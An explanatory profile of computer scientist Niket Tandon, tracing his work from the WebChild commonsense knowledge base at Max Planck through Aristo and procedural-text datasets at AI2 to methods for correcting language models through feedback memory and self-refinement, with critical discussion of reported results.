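# Niket Tandon: from commonsense knowledge at Max Planck to language models at AI2 and Microsoft Research

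## Who is Niket Tandon, and where has he worked?

Niket Tandon is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. He received his doctorate from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, Germany, in 2016, then worked at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) in Seattle until late 2024, and is now at Microsoft Research in Bangalore. He has written nearly all of his papers with others. The early ones are about giving machines commonsense knowledge, and many since about 2021 are about correcting language models through feedback. In a smaller number of papers, he and several psychologists compared models' moral judgments with people's.

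Commonsense knowledge means general facts about kinds of things and everyday events, such as that apples are round. People rarely say or write down such facts, because everyone they talk to already knows them. Tandon's doctoral thesis, *Commonsense Knowledge* (2016), uses rock climbing to distinguish this from encyclopedic knowledge. An encyclopedia can record that Alain Robert is a professional rock climber, which is a fact about one man. Commonsense knowledge includes facts about climbing in general, such as that a climber might need a rope and water.

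A knowledge base stores facts in machine-readable form, usually as triples of subject, relation and object. "Rocks are usually brown" becomes the triple *rock, hasColor, brown*. A person can read a triple, check it and delete it if it is wrong.

A language model, by contrast, is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Whatever it has learned about rocks is stored in its parameters, a very large set of numbers, and nobody can simply look it up there. Two common ways to change how a model answers are changing the prompt and retraining. The prompt is the text given to the model, including any instructions and examples. Adding "answer in one sentence" to a question takes a moment and doesn't change the model's parameters. Retraining changes the parameters using more data, which requires access to them and, for a big model, a lot of computing.

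### Early posts and the doctorate

Tandon has a bachelor's degree in computer science from Vellore Institute of Technology in India. His profile at Jio Institute, an Indian university, titled *Dr. Niket Tandon*, lists him as a former software engineer at IBM Labs in India and a former research intern at Microsoft. His AI2 staff biography, *Niket Tandon*, places the Microsoft post in Redmond and also lists a post at Yahoo R&D in Bangalore. Neither profile dates these jobs, and the internship may well have been during his graduate studies.

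Niket Tandon's entry in dblp, the standard bibliography of computer science, begins in 2009 with a simulation of robots that sniff the air and build maps of odors. A paper on measuring the similarity of tags followed in 2010. His first listed paper on commonsense knowledge, from 2011, is about deriving a database of such facts from the web. Tandon was its first author and wrote it with Gerard de Melo and Gerhard Weikum.

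Tandon did his doctorate under Weikum at the Max Planck Institute and Saarland University, where he had also taken his master's degree. He defended his thesis on 19 August 2016. Weikum, Henry Lieberman and Jilles Vreeken reviewed it, and Dietrich Klakow chaired the board. In the acknowledgements, Tandon thanked de Melo, who had no formal role in the examination, as "an excellent close-collaborator", and their joint papers support that description. The main product of these years was WebChild, a commonsense knowledge base that Tandon and his co-authors extracted automatically from the web and other sources.

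### AI2 and the Aristo project

Tandon's biographies at AI2 and Microsoft give no starting date for his time in Seattle. He was there by 10 November 2017, when *Tutorials* (2017), part of the CIKM conference program, listed him under AI2 as a presenter with de Melo and Aparna Varde. A 2017 journal paper he wrote with two AI2 researchers, Bhavana Dalvi Mishra and Peter Clark, suggests that he arrived some time earlier. He most likely arrived in late 2016 or the first half of 2017.

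In March 2019 the Ontolog Forum, which hosted his talk on common sense, introduced Tandon as a research scientist. He was a senior research scientist by March 2021, according to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Information to Wisdom* (2021), the page for a tutorial he helped teach. By the time he left AI2 in late 2024, he was a lead research scientist, the title listed for that job in Microsoft Research's *Niket Tandon*.

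At AI2 he belonged to the team behind Aristo, a project AI2 launched in 2014 to build a system that could reliably answer grade-school science questions. These questions are harder for a machine than they look. For example, one asks how the particles in a block of iron change when the block melts. To choose "the particles move more rapidly", a system must combine a scientific fact, that particles move faster at higher temperatures, with the commonsense knowledge that melting something involves heating it. The first version of Aristo scored well below 50% on fourth-grade multiple-choice tests. As late as 2016, the best AI system scored only 59.3% on an eighth-grade exam.

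Three years later Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019), in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, reported that Aristo had scored 91.6% on questions from New York State's eighth-grade science exam and over 83% on the twelfth-grade one. Both figures cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which the team estimated make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam and about 40% of the twelfth-grade exam. The eighth-grade test set had only 119 questions, of which Aristo got 109 right. But Aristo also averaged 93.3% on the eighth-grade exams from 2017 to 2019, which were written after the project began and which the team had kept out of its datasets.

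The 2019 system had eight programs, called solvers, that each tried to answer the question independently. The simplest joined each answer option to the question, sent the result to a search engine and picked the option with the best-matching sentence. Another measured how strongly the words in the question and in an option tend to occur together. A third used triples extracted from text, similar to the knowledge bases of Tandon's doctorate, to find the best set of links between question and answer.

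Two more solvers used the language models BERT and RoBERTa, released in 2018 and 2019. For each option, the solver gave the model some retrieved background sentences, the question and the option, and the model returned a score. The solver then chose the option with the highest score. The team had retrained both models on science questions, in most versions after training them on general reading comprehension.

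Three years after Tandon defended his doctorate, Aristo, the project he had joined, got most of its overall score from these two solvers. Both are models that contain no store of explicit facts like the one he had built for his doctorate.

Written knowledge still mattered a good deal, though. Clark and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen questions that the RoBERTa solver had got wrong. In 17 of them, none of the retrieved sentences supported the right answer. One question asked for a difference between an eagle and a pelican. The collection had no sentence comparing the two birds, and Aristo wrongly chose their method of reproduction. The solver had good evidence for the right option but chose another in only four of the 30 questions. In one odd error, Aristo retrieved several sentences giving the Moon's orbit as about 27.3 days, then chose 365 days over 30.

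Clark and colleagues tested whether Aristo reasoned or matched patterns in the wording. Giveaway phrases in the answers explain little of its performance, since a version trained on the answer options alone scored 38%, where guessing would have scored 25%. When the team added four wrong options to each question, chosen because they fooled the system, scores fell by about 10%. The team also tested separate skills without training Aristo on them. It scored 94% on made-up questions containing "not", and between 80% and 98% on questions that joined several conditions with "and". It scored 6% on counting how many objects a person in a short story is holding, well below chance, because it kept choosing "three", which was seldom right. The team concluded that Aristo was doing "some form of reasoning", though not in the way a person would. The counting result suggests that these skills depended heavily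 on what the training questions contained.

Tandon is the tenth of the paper's 14 authors, but the first ten names, from Clark to Tandon, are in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't show how much he contributed. He is not the first author of any paper cited for the eight solvers, though Clark and colleagues do cite a 2018 paper he led, as part of the project's later work with neural networks. His own biographies describe him only as a member of the team that built the system, which is about as much as the record supports.

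AI2 (2019) announced the result in its September newsletter, saying that it ended the work on school exams and that the team would move on to machine reasoning. By January 2023, AI2 (2023) described Aristo as "investigating how to repair bad chains of reasoning for AI models". Tandon's own papers had also shifted toward machine reasoning by then.

### Whom he worked with, and who led

In computer science, the person listed first on a paper usually did most of the work, and the person listed last is often a senior researcher who guided it. The Aristo paper is an exception, but the order of names is informative over a long list of papers.

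dblp lists 14 conference and workshop papers by Tandon from 2011 to 2016. He is first author of eight, including the 2014 paper that introduced WebChild. Weikum and de Melo each co-authored six of those eight, and de Melo also worked with Tandon on papers that other people led. The case for calling Tandon the main author is therefore strongest for his commonsense work.

At AI2, Tandon's most regular senior collaborator was Peter Clark, the research lead of Aristo. They published at least 16 papers together from 2017 to 2023. Many of the earlier ones are about procedural text, which describes a process step by step, such as a recipe or an account of photosynthesis. Tandon led one of these papers each year from 2018 to 2020. The first presented a model that used commonsense constraints to track what changes during a process, the second a set of "what if" questions, and the third a dataset of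 changes in everyday how-to instructions. He also co-wrote others, including the 2018 paper behind ProPara, a widely used collection of paragraphs about processes. Bhavana Dalvi led that paper, and Tandon was third of its five authors.

Tandon did most of his work on feedback with Aman Madaan. They wrote six conference papers together from 2021 to 2023, and Madaan is first author of five. Those five include a 2022 paper on storing users' corrections and adding them to later prompts, and *Self-Refine* (2023), in which a model criticizes and revises its own output. Tandon is second of 16 authors on *Self-Refine*. He led the sixth paper, *Learning to repair* (2022), with Madaan as second author.

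Tandon works with Kurt Gray and Danica Dillion, psychologists who study moral judgment, on whether models judge as people do. The only paper dblp lists by all three is *WorldValuesBench* (2024), though dblp covers computer science and is a poor guide to psychology papers. *WorldValuesBench* tests how well language models predict the values of people from different backgrounds. Wenlong Zhao led it, and Tandon is third of six authors.

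Tandon's place in the author lists shifts again toward the end of his AI2 years. From the start of 2023 to June 2024, dblp lists eight conference papers by him. He is first author of none and last author of four, whose first authors are Afra Feyza Akyürek, EunJeong Hwang, Anshita Gupta and Li Zhang. This looks like the usual move from doing experiments to guiding other people's, and it fits his later title of lead research scientist. Calling a 2023 result "Tandon's" would therefore usually give him credit that belongs first to someone else.

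### PQRS Research and the move to Microsoft

Outside his work for employers, Tandon founded PQRS Research, an organization that offers research opportunities to undergraduates from what his biographies call underrepresented institutes. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics tutorial page describes it as an online project mentorship organization, through which he had supervised several undergraduate and graduate theses by March 2021. According to his short biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, it gives these students "a research footing". The biographies do not give the number of students who have taken part or describe what they went on to do, so it is hard to tell how large the effort is.

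Tandon left AI2 in late 2024 and is now a principal research scientist at Microsoft Research in Bangalore, where he once worked for Yahoo. His Microsoft Research page describes his work as "customizing AI copilots with private data". Copilots are assistants, built on language models, that help people with tasks such as writing or programming. Customizing them with private data means adapting them to a person's or organization's own material, such as a company's internal documents, which general models are not normally trained on.

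The same page mentions "methods to inject guidance into language models", with knowledge and feedback as examples of guidance. The term could cover both the commonsense facts he collected in Saarbrücken and the user corrections he worked with in Seattle.

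## How did he try to give machines common sense?

Tandon first tried to collect commonsense knowledge automatically from the web. Later, at AI2, he and his colleagues built tests and models for reading texts that describe things changing.

Commonsense facts are scarce in writing. A program can partly make up for this by reading more text, but people also write about unusual things far more often than those things occur. This tendency, called reporting bias, makes word counts a poor guide to the truth. In his doctoral thesis, Tandon gives the example of pink elephants, which appear in text because of toys and because "seeing pink elephants" is a joke about drunkenness.

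Earlier projects had people enter the facts. Cyc, which began in the early 1980s, relied on specialists to write facts in a formal language. According to Cyc's documentation, a subject expert could add about 25 facts an hour. By Tandon's count, Cyc held fewer than a million triples after about 15 years. ConceptNet grew faster because it drew on statements from thousands of volunteers, but most of its triples used vague relations such as "conceptually related to".

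ConceptNet also stored words without recording which meaning was intended. "The plant is green" can describe the color of a living plant or a factory that does little harm to the environment. The triple *plant, hasProperty, green* covers both, so a program might wrongly infer that factories are green in color. WebChild was meant to distinguish such meanings. It used WordNet, a database that lists the senses of each English word with a short definition of each, and replaced hasProperty with 19 narrower relations, such as hasColor, hasTaste and evokesEmotion.

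### How WebChild sorted words into meanings

Tandon, de Melo and colleagues published the property method in *WebChild* (2014), and the thesis explains it in full. The method starts from a Google collection of 1.2 billion five-word sequences from the web, each listed with its frequency. It searches these for an adjective directly before a noun ("tasty apple"), or for a noun, a linking verb and an adjective ("apple was really tasty"). The search produced 3.6 million noun-adjective pairs. Many were wrong, and none were labeled with a word sense or one of the 19 relations.

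Earlier researchers had searched for explicit statements such as "brown is a color of dogs", which give the relation directly. They found very few, because people just write "brown dog".

To sort the pairs, the method builds a graph, a set of linked points that are each a word or a WordNet sense. Each link has a weight, which is high when the two points are closely related. The link between two adjectives gets a high weight if they often describe the same nouns, and the link between two senses gets one if they are close together in WordNet or their definitions share words. The weight of a link between a word and one of its senses depends on how well the sense's definition fits the words that appear with that word on the web.

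The next step is label propagation. A few points, called seeds, start with a known label, such as "belongs to hasTaste". Every other point then repeatedly updates its label from its neighbors, so labels spread from the seeds, mostly along strong links. The program picks the seeds automatically. For adjectives, it takes those that both WordNet and the web patterns suggest for a relation. Tandon says the method needs between 20 and 50 seeds.

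The algorithm looks for the labeling with the lowest total penalty, or loss, which has three terms:

- The first grows when a seed ends up with a different label from the one it started with.
- The second grows when two strongly linked points end up with different labels.
- The third pulls points toward a "dummy" label, which means that the relation doesn't apply. The pull depends on how many links a point has.

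The program accepts a point for a relation only if its score for that relation is higher than its dummy score. The third term is based on the assumption that points with many links are unreliable, because they can spread a label to points where it doesn't belong. Tandon notes that this also penalizes some good adjectives, which have many links only because they are common.

For each relation, the method goes through this process three times, once each for adjectives, nouns and whole assertions. One example is the relation hasTaste and the word "java", which in WordNet can mean an Indonesian island, a coffee or a programming language. The web pairs include "java, tasty", "java, easy" and "java, hilly".

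The first run finds the adjective senses that can describe a taste. It accepts "hot" in the sense of spicy but not in the sense of wanted by the police. In the second run, "java" becomes a candidate because it appears with "tasty", and one sense of "tasty" is on the list of tastes. The graph links "java" to all three of its senses, and the coffee sense gets the hasTaste label.

The third run works with noun-adjective pairs. It expands "java, tasty" into every combination of the two words' senses, then deletes those whose noun or adjective failed an earlier run, which removes the island and the programming language. It then links the remaining pairs by multiplying the similarity of their nouns by the similarity of their adjectives. By this measure "red car" is close to "pink car" and to "red vehicle", and a label on one pair can spread to the others. When Tandon skipped this run and just combined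 the accepted nouns with the accepted adjectives, 62% of the assertions were correct, compared with 82% for the full method.

### How good the knowledge base was

The finished knowledge base has about 4.3 million property assertions. Their estimated accuracy is 82%, plus or minus three points, based on samples that people checked by hand. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *WebChild* page gives an accuracy of over 80%. Accuracy varied by relation, from 95% for appearance to about 70% for color, taste and weight, though the margins for those three were 15 points. Two older methods that Tandon adapted for comparison reached 35% and 40%. Neither could choose between a word's senses, so he gave each word its most common one, which probably lowered their scores.

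The 82% is less impressive than it sounds, because the judges accepted any assertion that *can* be true. "Apples are brown" would pass, since some are. The evaluation didn't test whether the assertions describe what apples are usually like, which a machine with common sense needs to know.

The property method doesn't solve reporting bias either, as Tandon acknowledges. The graph can make it worse, because pink and gray are closely related in WordNet and therefore strongly linked, so good evidence for gray elephants also raises the score of pink ones. He suggested checking assertions against photographs. In a collection of 100 million images from the photo site Flickr, "elephant" appeared with "dusty", "brown" or "grey" three times as often as with "pink". WebChild also can't record negative facts, such as that elephants are never pink.

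The full WebChild has over 18 million assertions. Besides the properties, these include 6.7 million about parts and wholes, 6.1 million about activities, many of them from movie scripts, and 1.1 million comparisons, such as juice being sweeter than water. Tandon calls it by far the largest automatically constructed commonsense knowledge base, but a table in his first chapter lists a larger, earlier one with over 20 million triples. Tandon, de Melo and Weikum (2011) had described that resource in *Deriving a Web-Scale Common Sense Fact Database*.

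The earlier resource was cruder, with ambiguous words and fewer than 100 broad relations, while WebChild had more than 1,000 narrow ones. Its precision, the share of its facts that are correct, is also in some doubt, because the 2011 paper puts it on a par with ConceptNet's while the thesis calls it "rather low". So WebChild was the largest resource in the table to separate word senses, but not the largest overall. The thesis's conclusion more carefully calls it "one of the largest".

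Tandon also tested whether the knowledge was useful, with mixed results. In one test, a program had to list members of a class such as "river" or "chocolate". On common nouns, 92% of WebChild's top five answers were right, against 72% for Google Sets, a tool that extends a list from examples. On proper nouns, WebChild scored 52% and Google Sets 68%. There were only five classes of each kind, so the gaps were five and four answers out of 25. Easy answers may also have raised WebChild's common-noun score, since all five of its answers for "chocolate" contain the word, such as "chocolate bar" and "chocolate cake".

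In a second test, a system used the facts about parts to recognize kinds of objects for which it had no training images. For example, a system that can spot the wheels of cars and the seats of chairs might recognize a wheelchair. The right answer was among the system's top five guesses 25.5% of the time, a small gain over the 23.8% achieved with part-whole facts from a web search. The earlier study Tandon built on had reached 35% by other means.

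WebChild did far better than a search engine that matched words at finding scenes in scripts, plot descriptions and novels. On average, 88% of its top five results were relevant, against 4% for the word search. For "man shoots video", the word search returned a scene of a woman firing a video game gun. But only two people wrote the 100 queries, one of them an author of the work, and each query had to fit a template of who does what, where and when, which suited the knowledge base.

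### From collecting facts to following a process

At AI2, Tandon and his colleagues moved from collecting commonsense knowledge to using it to understand procedural text. A knowledge base can include the fact that plants are green, but understanding a passage about photosynthesis also requires tracking where the water is after each step, much of which the text leaves unstated. One passage describes carbon dioxide entering a leaf and later a mixture forming sugar. When asked where the sugar forms, a leading reading system of the time answered "glucose" instead of the leaf.

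For the ProPara dataset, Dalvi Mishra, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Tracking State Changes in Procedural Text*, had crowd workers write short accounts of scientific processes. Annotators then recorded where each thing was after every sentence, and whether it existed at all. A simplified example for photosynthesis looks like this:

| Step | Water | Light | Carbon dioxide | Mixture | Sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
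| Before the start | soil | sun | unknown | none | none |
| Roots absorb water from the soil | roots | sun | unknown | none | none |
| The water flows to the leaf | leaf | sun | unknown | none | none |
| Light and carbon dioxide enter the leaf | leaf | leaf | leaf | none | none |
| The three combine into a mixture | none | none | none | leaf | none |
| The mixture forms sugar | none | none | none | none | leaf |

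ProPara has 488 paragraphs about 183 processes, with 81,345 annotations. Systems had to predict whether each thing in a process was created, destroyed or moved, and when and where. Two systems that had done very well on machine-written stories scored about 26%. The better of the team's own models, ProGlobal, reached about 45%, while the estimated upper limit for people was about 80%. In a sample of 100 of ProGlobal's errors, 37 involved something whose creation or destruction the text didn't state, such as fuel that a generator uses up.

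ProGlobal also made mistakes that no person would make, such as having water move "from the water to gravity" in a paragraph about hydroelectric power. To prevent such errors, Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues built ProStruct, a model that considers the paragraph as a whole (*Reasoning about Actions and State Changes by Injecting Commonsense Knowledge*, 2018). For each sentence, it estimates how likely each thing in the paragraph is to be created, destroyed, moved or left unchanged. With five things, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations for one sentence, and each further sentence multiplies the number. ProStruct searches these for the most plausible sequence of changes, guided by two kinds of commonsense knowledge.

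Hard rules remove impossible sequences. A thing must exist before it can move or be destroyed, it can't be created if it already exists, and it can't change before the text mentions it. Three more rules are numerical limits from the training data, such as a maximum number of times one thing can go in and out of existence.

Soft preferences make the model less likely to predict unusual changes without forbidding them. Trees rarely move, for example, but they can. To estimate how likely each change was, the team collected web sentences about each topic and counted how often they described a given thing as moving, appearing or being destroyed. Without the preferences, the model predicted that a generator moves during the production of nuclear power. The web sentences had no example of this, and with the preferences the model no longer predicted it.

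These are again word counts, which Tandon had warned about in his thesis. They are probably more reliable here, because people describing a process usually mention the main changes, but they seldom mention that an elephant is gray.

ProStruct scored 53.7 on F1, compared with 49.4 for ProGlobal. F1 combines precision, the share of a system's predictions that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it finds. Precision rose from 46.7% to 74.2%, but recall fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, so ProStruct made far fewer false predictions but missed more real changes. On a separate set of paragraphs, removing the soft preferences lowered F1 from 56.9 to 53.7. Removing the hard rules lowered it only to 56.1, but the model had already trained with them. Training without any of this knowledge was impractical because one pass through the data took more than three hours, compared with less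 than ten minutes with it.

The preferences could also cause errors. In a paragraph about how oil forms, the model had correctly predicted that sediment is destroyed, but the web counts pushed it to the wrong answer. The web sentences describing this used the word "deposits" instead of "sediment". WebChild's links between related senses were meant for such problems, but ProStruct used fresh web searches instead of WebChild.

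### "What if" questions

ProPara tests whether models understand what happens in a process, while *WIQA* (Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether they can predict what would happen if something were different. Crowd workers drew 2,107 influence graphs, in which arrows show that one change increases or reduces another. A program then turned paths through these graphs into 40,695 multiple-choice questions.

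The answer comes from multiplying the signs along the path. In a paragraph about beach erosion, stronger wind makes bigger waves (+), and bigger waves cause more erosion (+), so stronger wind means more erosion. If the wind stops, the first sign becomes negative, which makes the product negative and means less erosion. For questions with the third possible answer, "no effect", the program took a change from an unrelated paragraph, such as more wildfires.

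The best model in 2019, a version of BERT that the team had retrained on the questions, got 73.8% right. People got 96.3%, an estimate from three people who each answered the same 100 questions. BERT still scored 62.4% when the team trained and tested it without the paragraphs, which they took as a sign that it had already learned something about cause and effect from ordinary text.

Much of BERT's score came from spotting irrelevant changes, which it did correctly 89.4% of the time. It got 56.1% on questions where the change mattered but the paragraph didn't mention it, which are the questions where a reader most needs commonsense knowledge. A crude rule that matches "more" with "more" and "less" with "less" got 53.6% on the same questions. The rule had an advantage because it almost never answered "no effect", but the small gap suggests that BERT did little causal reasoning on these questions.

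ProPara tracked only whether things existed and where they were. *A Dataset for Tracking Entities in Open Domain Procedural Text* (Tandon, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2020) removed that limit with OpenPI, a dataset that takes its texts from the how-to site WikiHow. A system has to name, in its own words, the thing that changes, which of its properties changes, and the state of that property before and after. In a text about using potatoes to keep a car window from fogging, the window may go from foggy to sticky to clear. A leading text-generating model of the time had an F1 score of 16.1%.

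### What later language models changed

All these scores are for models from 2018 to 2020 and are of little use for judging what models can do now. On WIQA, Zheng and Kordjamshidi (2021), in *Relational Gating for "What If" Reasoning*, reported a new best result with a model that compares pairs of related words and phrases in the question and the paragraph. On open-ended tracking in the style of OpenPI, *Understand the Dynamic World* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes listed changes that were plausible but unrelated to the step, such as a change in someone's hunger.

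Later studies of the same skill mostly use new tasks, so their scores aren't comparable with ProPara's. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track changing states, especially when they wrote out their reasoning. Older models could do the task at first but often failed after a certain number of steps.

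Long sequences remained hard for some newer models too. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, two worked examples and a series of changes to follow. Its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 57.3% as the number of changes grew. In more natural stories, models can now track changes better than people. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports this even for models with fewer than a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

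Language models also weakened the case for building large commonsense knowledge bases, whether by hand, like Cyc, or automatically, like WebChild. BERT's score on WIQA without the paragraphs shows that it had picked up some everyday knowledge without anyone writing or extracting triples. But because BERT learned from text, reporting bias may well affect such models too.

Tandon's former colleagues in Saarbrücken kept building knowledge bases. Their Max Planck Institute project page describes Ascent++, a collection of 2 million assertions about 10,000 popular concepts. WebChild has far more assertions, but those in Ascent++ can include details that a plain triple cannot hold. The group has also published work on collecting negative facts about everyday concepts, which WebChild could not record.

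## How did he try to correct language models without retraining them?

Language models learned much everyday knowledge from text but still made mistakes, and retraining a model to fix those mistakes can change its behavior in unexpected ways. From 2021, Tandon and his colleagues looked for ways to correct a model through its prompt, or to repair its output, without changing its parameters.

### A memory of users' corrections

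In *MemPrompt* (2022), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues gave GPT-3 a growing memory of users' corrections. A program searches this memory when a similar query arrives. Madaan and Tandon contributed equally.

In their main example, a user asks "What word is similar to good?" and wants a synonym. GPT-3 answers "The homophone of good is: wood." (Homophones are words that sound the same, and "good" and "wood" only rhyme, so "wood" isn't a homophone either.) The user replies that "similar to" means "with similar meaning", and the system stores the question with this correction. When the user later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the system finds the earlier question and adds its correction to the prompt, and GPT-3 answers "The synonym of surprised is: amazed."

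GPT-3 generates its interpretation of the question along with its answer, and the user corrects the interpretation if it is wrong. Someone who asks for a synonym may not know one, but can easily see that GPT-3 has misinterpreted the question as a request for a homophone. A few worked examples in the prompt show GPT-3 how to generate an interpretation and follow a correction. The method can mislead users when the interpretation is wrong but the answer is right, or vice versa, though Madaan and colleagues found this rare on their tasks.

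The right correction is harder to find when similar situations are described in different words. Filling in a false time sheet at work and telling your parents you are studying when you are at a party have almost no words in common, but both are cases of lying to authority. For such situations, the team trained a second, smaller model to guess what the correction would say, then searched the memory for the stored correction closest to that guess. The system therefore required some training, although GPT-3 itself was not retrained.

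The team tested the memory on two word tasks and two ethical ones. In the first word task, GPT-3 had to give a synonym, antonym, homophone, definition or example sentence. In the second, it had to unscramble a word, such as "puppy" from "yppup". In the ethical tasks, the model had to judge a situation, such as running a blender at 3 a.m., and name the moral issue involved. One of these tasks offered ten categories, such as harm and loyalty, and the other used free wording.

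| Task | GPT-3 alone | Recent corrections in every prompt | Feedback memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word relations | 37% | 80% | 98% |
| Scrambled words | 77% | 91% | 90% |
| Ethics, ten categories | 48.3% | – | 60.0% |
| Ethics, free wording | 34.4% | – | 45.2% |

The word scores measure how often GPT-3 interpreted the question correctly. The team didn't score its answers separately, but observed that a correct interpretation almost always led to a correct answer.

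The experiments also used a program in place of real users. It took the right correction from the dataset whenever GPT-3 went wrong, though in some runs it did so only half the time. Real people would sometimes give corrections that are mistaken, malicious or in conflict with someone else's. The word tasks suit a memory of corrections unusually well, because each has only five kinds of request and one correction can fix many later questions. On scrambled words, filling the prompt with recent corrections worked as well as searching for the relevant one, although the longer prompts cost about three times as much.

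The ethical scores, which are much lower, are probably a better guide to performance on harder tasks. In half of the errors the team examined in the free-wording version, GPT-3 had focused on an unimportant part of the situation. One 20-year-old wrote about forgetting simple spellings and bumping into things. GPT-3 interpreted this as wanting to kill yourself and judged it bad, while the dataset's answer was that seeking medical attention is good.

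Madaan and colleagues saw a memory as a buffer between rounds of retraining, which would take place a week to several months apart. The memory would stop a model from repeating its mistakes and collect material for the next round.

### Training a second model to make repairs

Before MemPrompt, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) tried a design that relied more on training. *Learning to Repair* used an existing model that writes plans for everyday goals. The model's plan for seeing an alligator allowed driving to the zoo and getting in the car to happen in either order. A user could then comment, "Get in a car before driving." A separate corrector model turns the comment into a specific edit and applies it to the finished plan, whereas MemPrompt would add the comment to the prompt.

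The team trained the corrector on 843 examples of faulty plans with comments and edits from crowd workers. Given a user's comment on a plan, the corrector produced exactly the expected edit about 38% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a version trained without comments. The 38% figure is probably too low, because about a third of the "wrong" edits in a sample of 50 were acceptable. When the team supplied irrelevant comments, the score fell to 3%, so the corrector depends on what the comment says.

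The system also stored comments for reuse, but this worked less well. The team changed details in 72 test plans, such as a bus to a train, so that comments on the originals would still apply. The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 7 points from remembered comments, but the results table shows almost 10, from 6.9% to 16.7%. In a set this small, that is a rise from five exact repairs to twelve. Even with the right comment supplied directly, the corrector made only 16 exact repairs, so the search for old comments wasn't the main obstacle.

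### A model that criticizes itself

Both designs need a person to notice the mistake. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) instead has a single model write a draft, write feedback on it, and use that feedback to rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Each new prompt includes the earlier drafts and feedback, so the model is less likely to repeat a mistake. The method keeps no memory for the next user's question, so it improves only the current answer.

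For example, a model asked for code to add the numbers from 1 to N first writes a loop that adds them one at a time. It then generates feedback that the loop is slow and that the formula N(N+1)/2 would be better. The rewritten code uses the formula.

The team tried this on seven tasks with three models. These are the scores for GPT-4, the strongest:

| Task | What the score measures | GPT-4 alone | With Self-Refine |
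|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | judges' preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | judges' preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Inventing an acronym | judges' preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code easier to read | well-named variables | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Making code faster | programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Using 20 to 30 given words in a text | words included | 15.0 | 45.0 |
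| Solving math word problems | problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The average gain across all tasks and models was about 20 points, but that figure combines different kinds of scores. For conversation, judges compared the two replies directly, so 25.4 and 74.6 add up to 100. The refined reply won about three times as often as the first draft, a good result, but the 49-point gap doesn't mean that 49% more replies became acceptable.

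The feedback itself helped. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it rewrote its text without feedback. People also preferred the refined outputs to four separate first drafts, so the gains didn't come just from having more attempts. But Vicuna-13B, a small and weaker model of the time, often repeated its first answer or made up a conversation instead of revising.

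Math was the exception. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so the rewriting step had almost nothing to act on. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

### The dispute over self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at this weakness in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with no outside help. GPT-4's score on grade-school math problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in these questions often look plausible, and asking a model to find problems with its answer can push it toward one of them.

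Earlier studies had reported gains on the same kinds of questions, but Huang and colleagues traced these gains to the researchers' use of the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. This meant that a model never revised an answer that was already right. GPT-3.5's math score rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with this method, but without it the model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

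So far this is compatible with Self-Refine, whose own math results were flat. The more damaging test was on one of Self-Refine's successes, a task that required the model to use 20 to 30 given words. Huang and colleagues noticed that the original prompt never clearly told the model to use *all* the words, while the feedback step did. When they added that instruction to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% of the words in one attempt, compared with 67.0% for Self-Refine with the original prompt. Applying Self-Refine's feedback step to the better first drafts lowered the score to 75.1%.

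The rerun by Huang and colleagues shows that part of a gain from self-correction can come from instructions that were missing from the first prompt. The conversation and acronym tasks may have the same problem, because a first prompt can easily leave out what counts as a good reply or acronym. This doesn't overturn all seven results, since Huang and colleagues reran only one task and accept that models may judge style or safety better than they judge reasoning.

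Some of the evidence against self-criticism came from Tandon's own group. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include Madaan, Clark and Tandon, tested self-written feedback on alphabetizing lists of words. GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly at first. After acting on its own feedback, it got only 21.6% right, and a second version of GPT-3 got 58.6%.

They trained a separate critic with 770 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The critic first learns from examples of written criticism. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it comments on an answer, GPT-3 revises the answer, and the critic receives a reward based on how close the revision is to a reference answer. GPT-3 itself never changes, so the method works with models that outsiders can use but not retrain.

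The results were modest. GPT-3 alphabetized 66.1% of lists correctly with the critic and 65.9% with the fixed instruction "Improve the answer". The critic did better over repeated rounds, in which the fixed instruction sometimes scrambled lists that were already correct. On everyday plans, the critic beat the other automatic methods on most measures, but human criticism was far better, scoring 40.7 to the critic's 22.1 on one measure of word overlap with a reference plan. Evidently GPT-3 could use good feedback, but such feedback was hard to produce automatically.

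### Memory and self-correction in later models

The argument continued after 2023. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) takes the opposite side in its title, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot" in models' self-correction. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) includes Self-Refine among many ways to get better answers by using more computation on each question.

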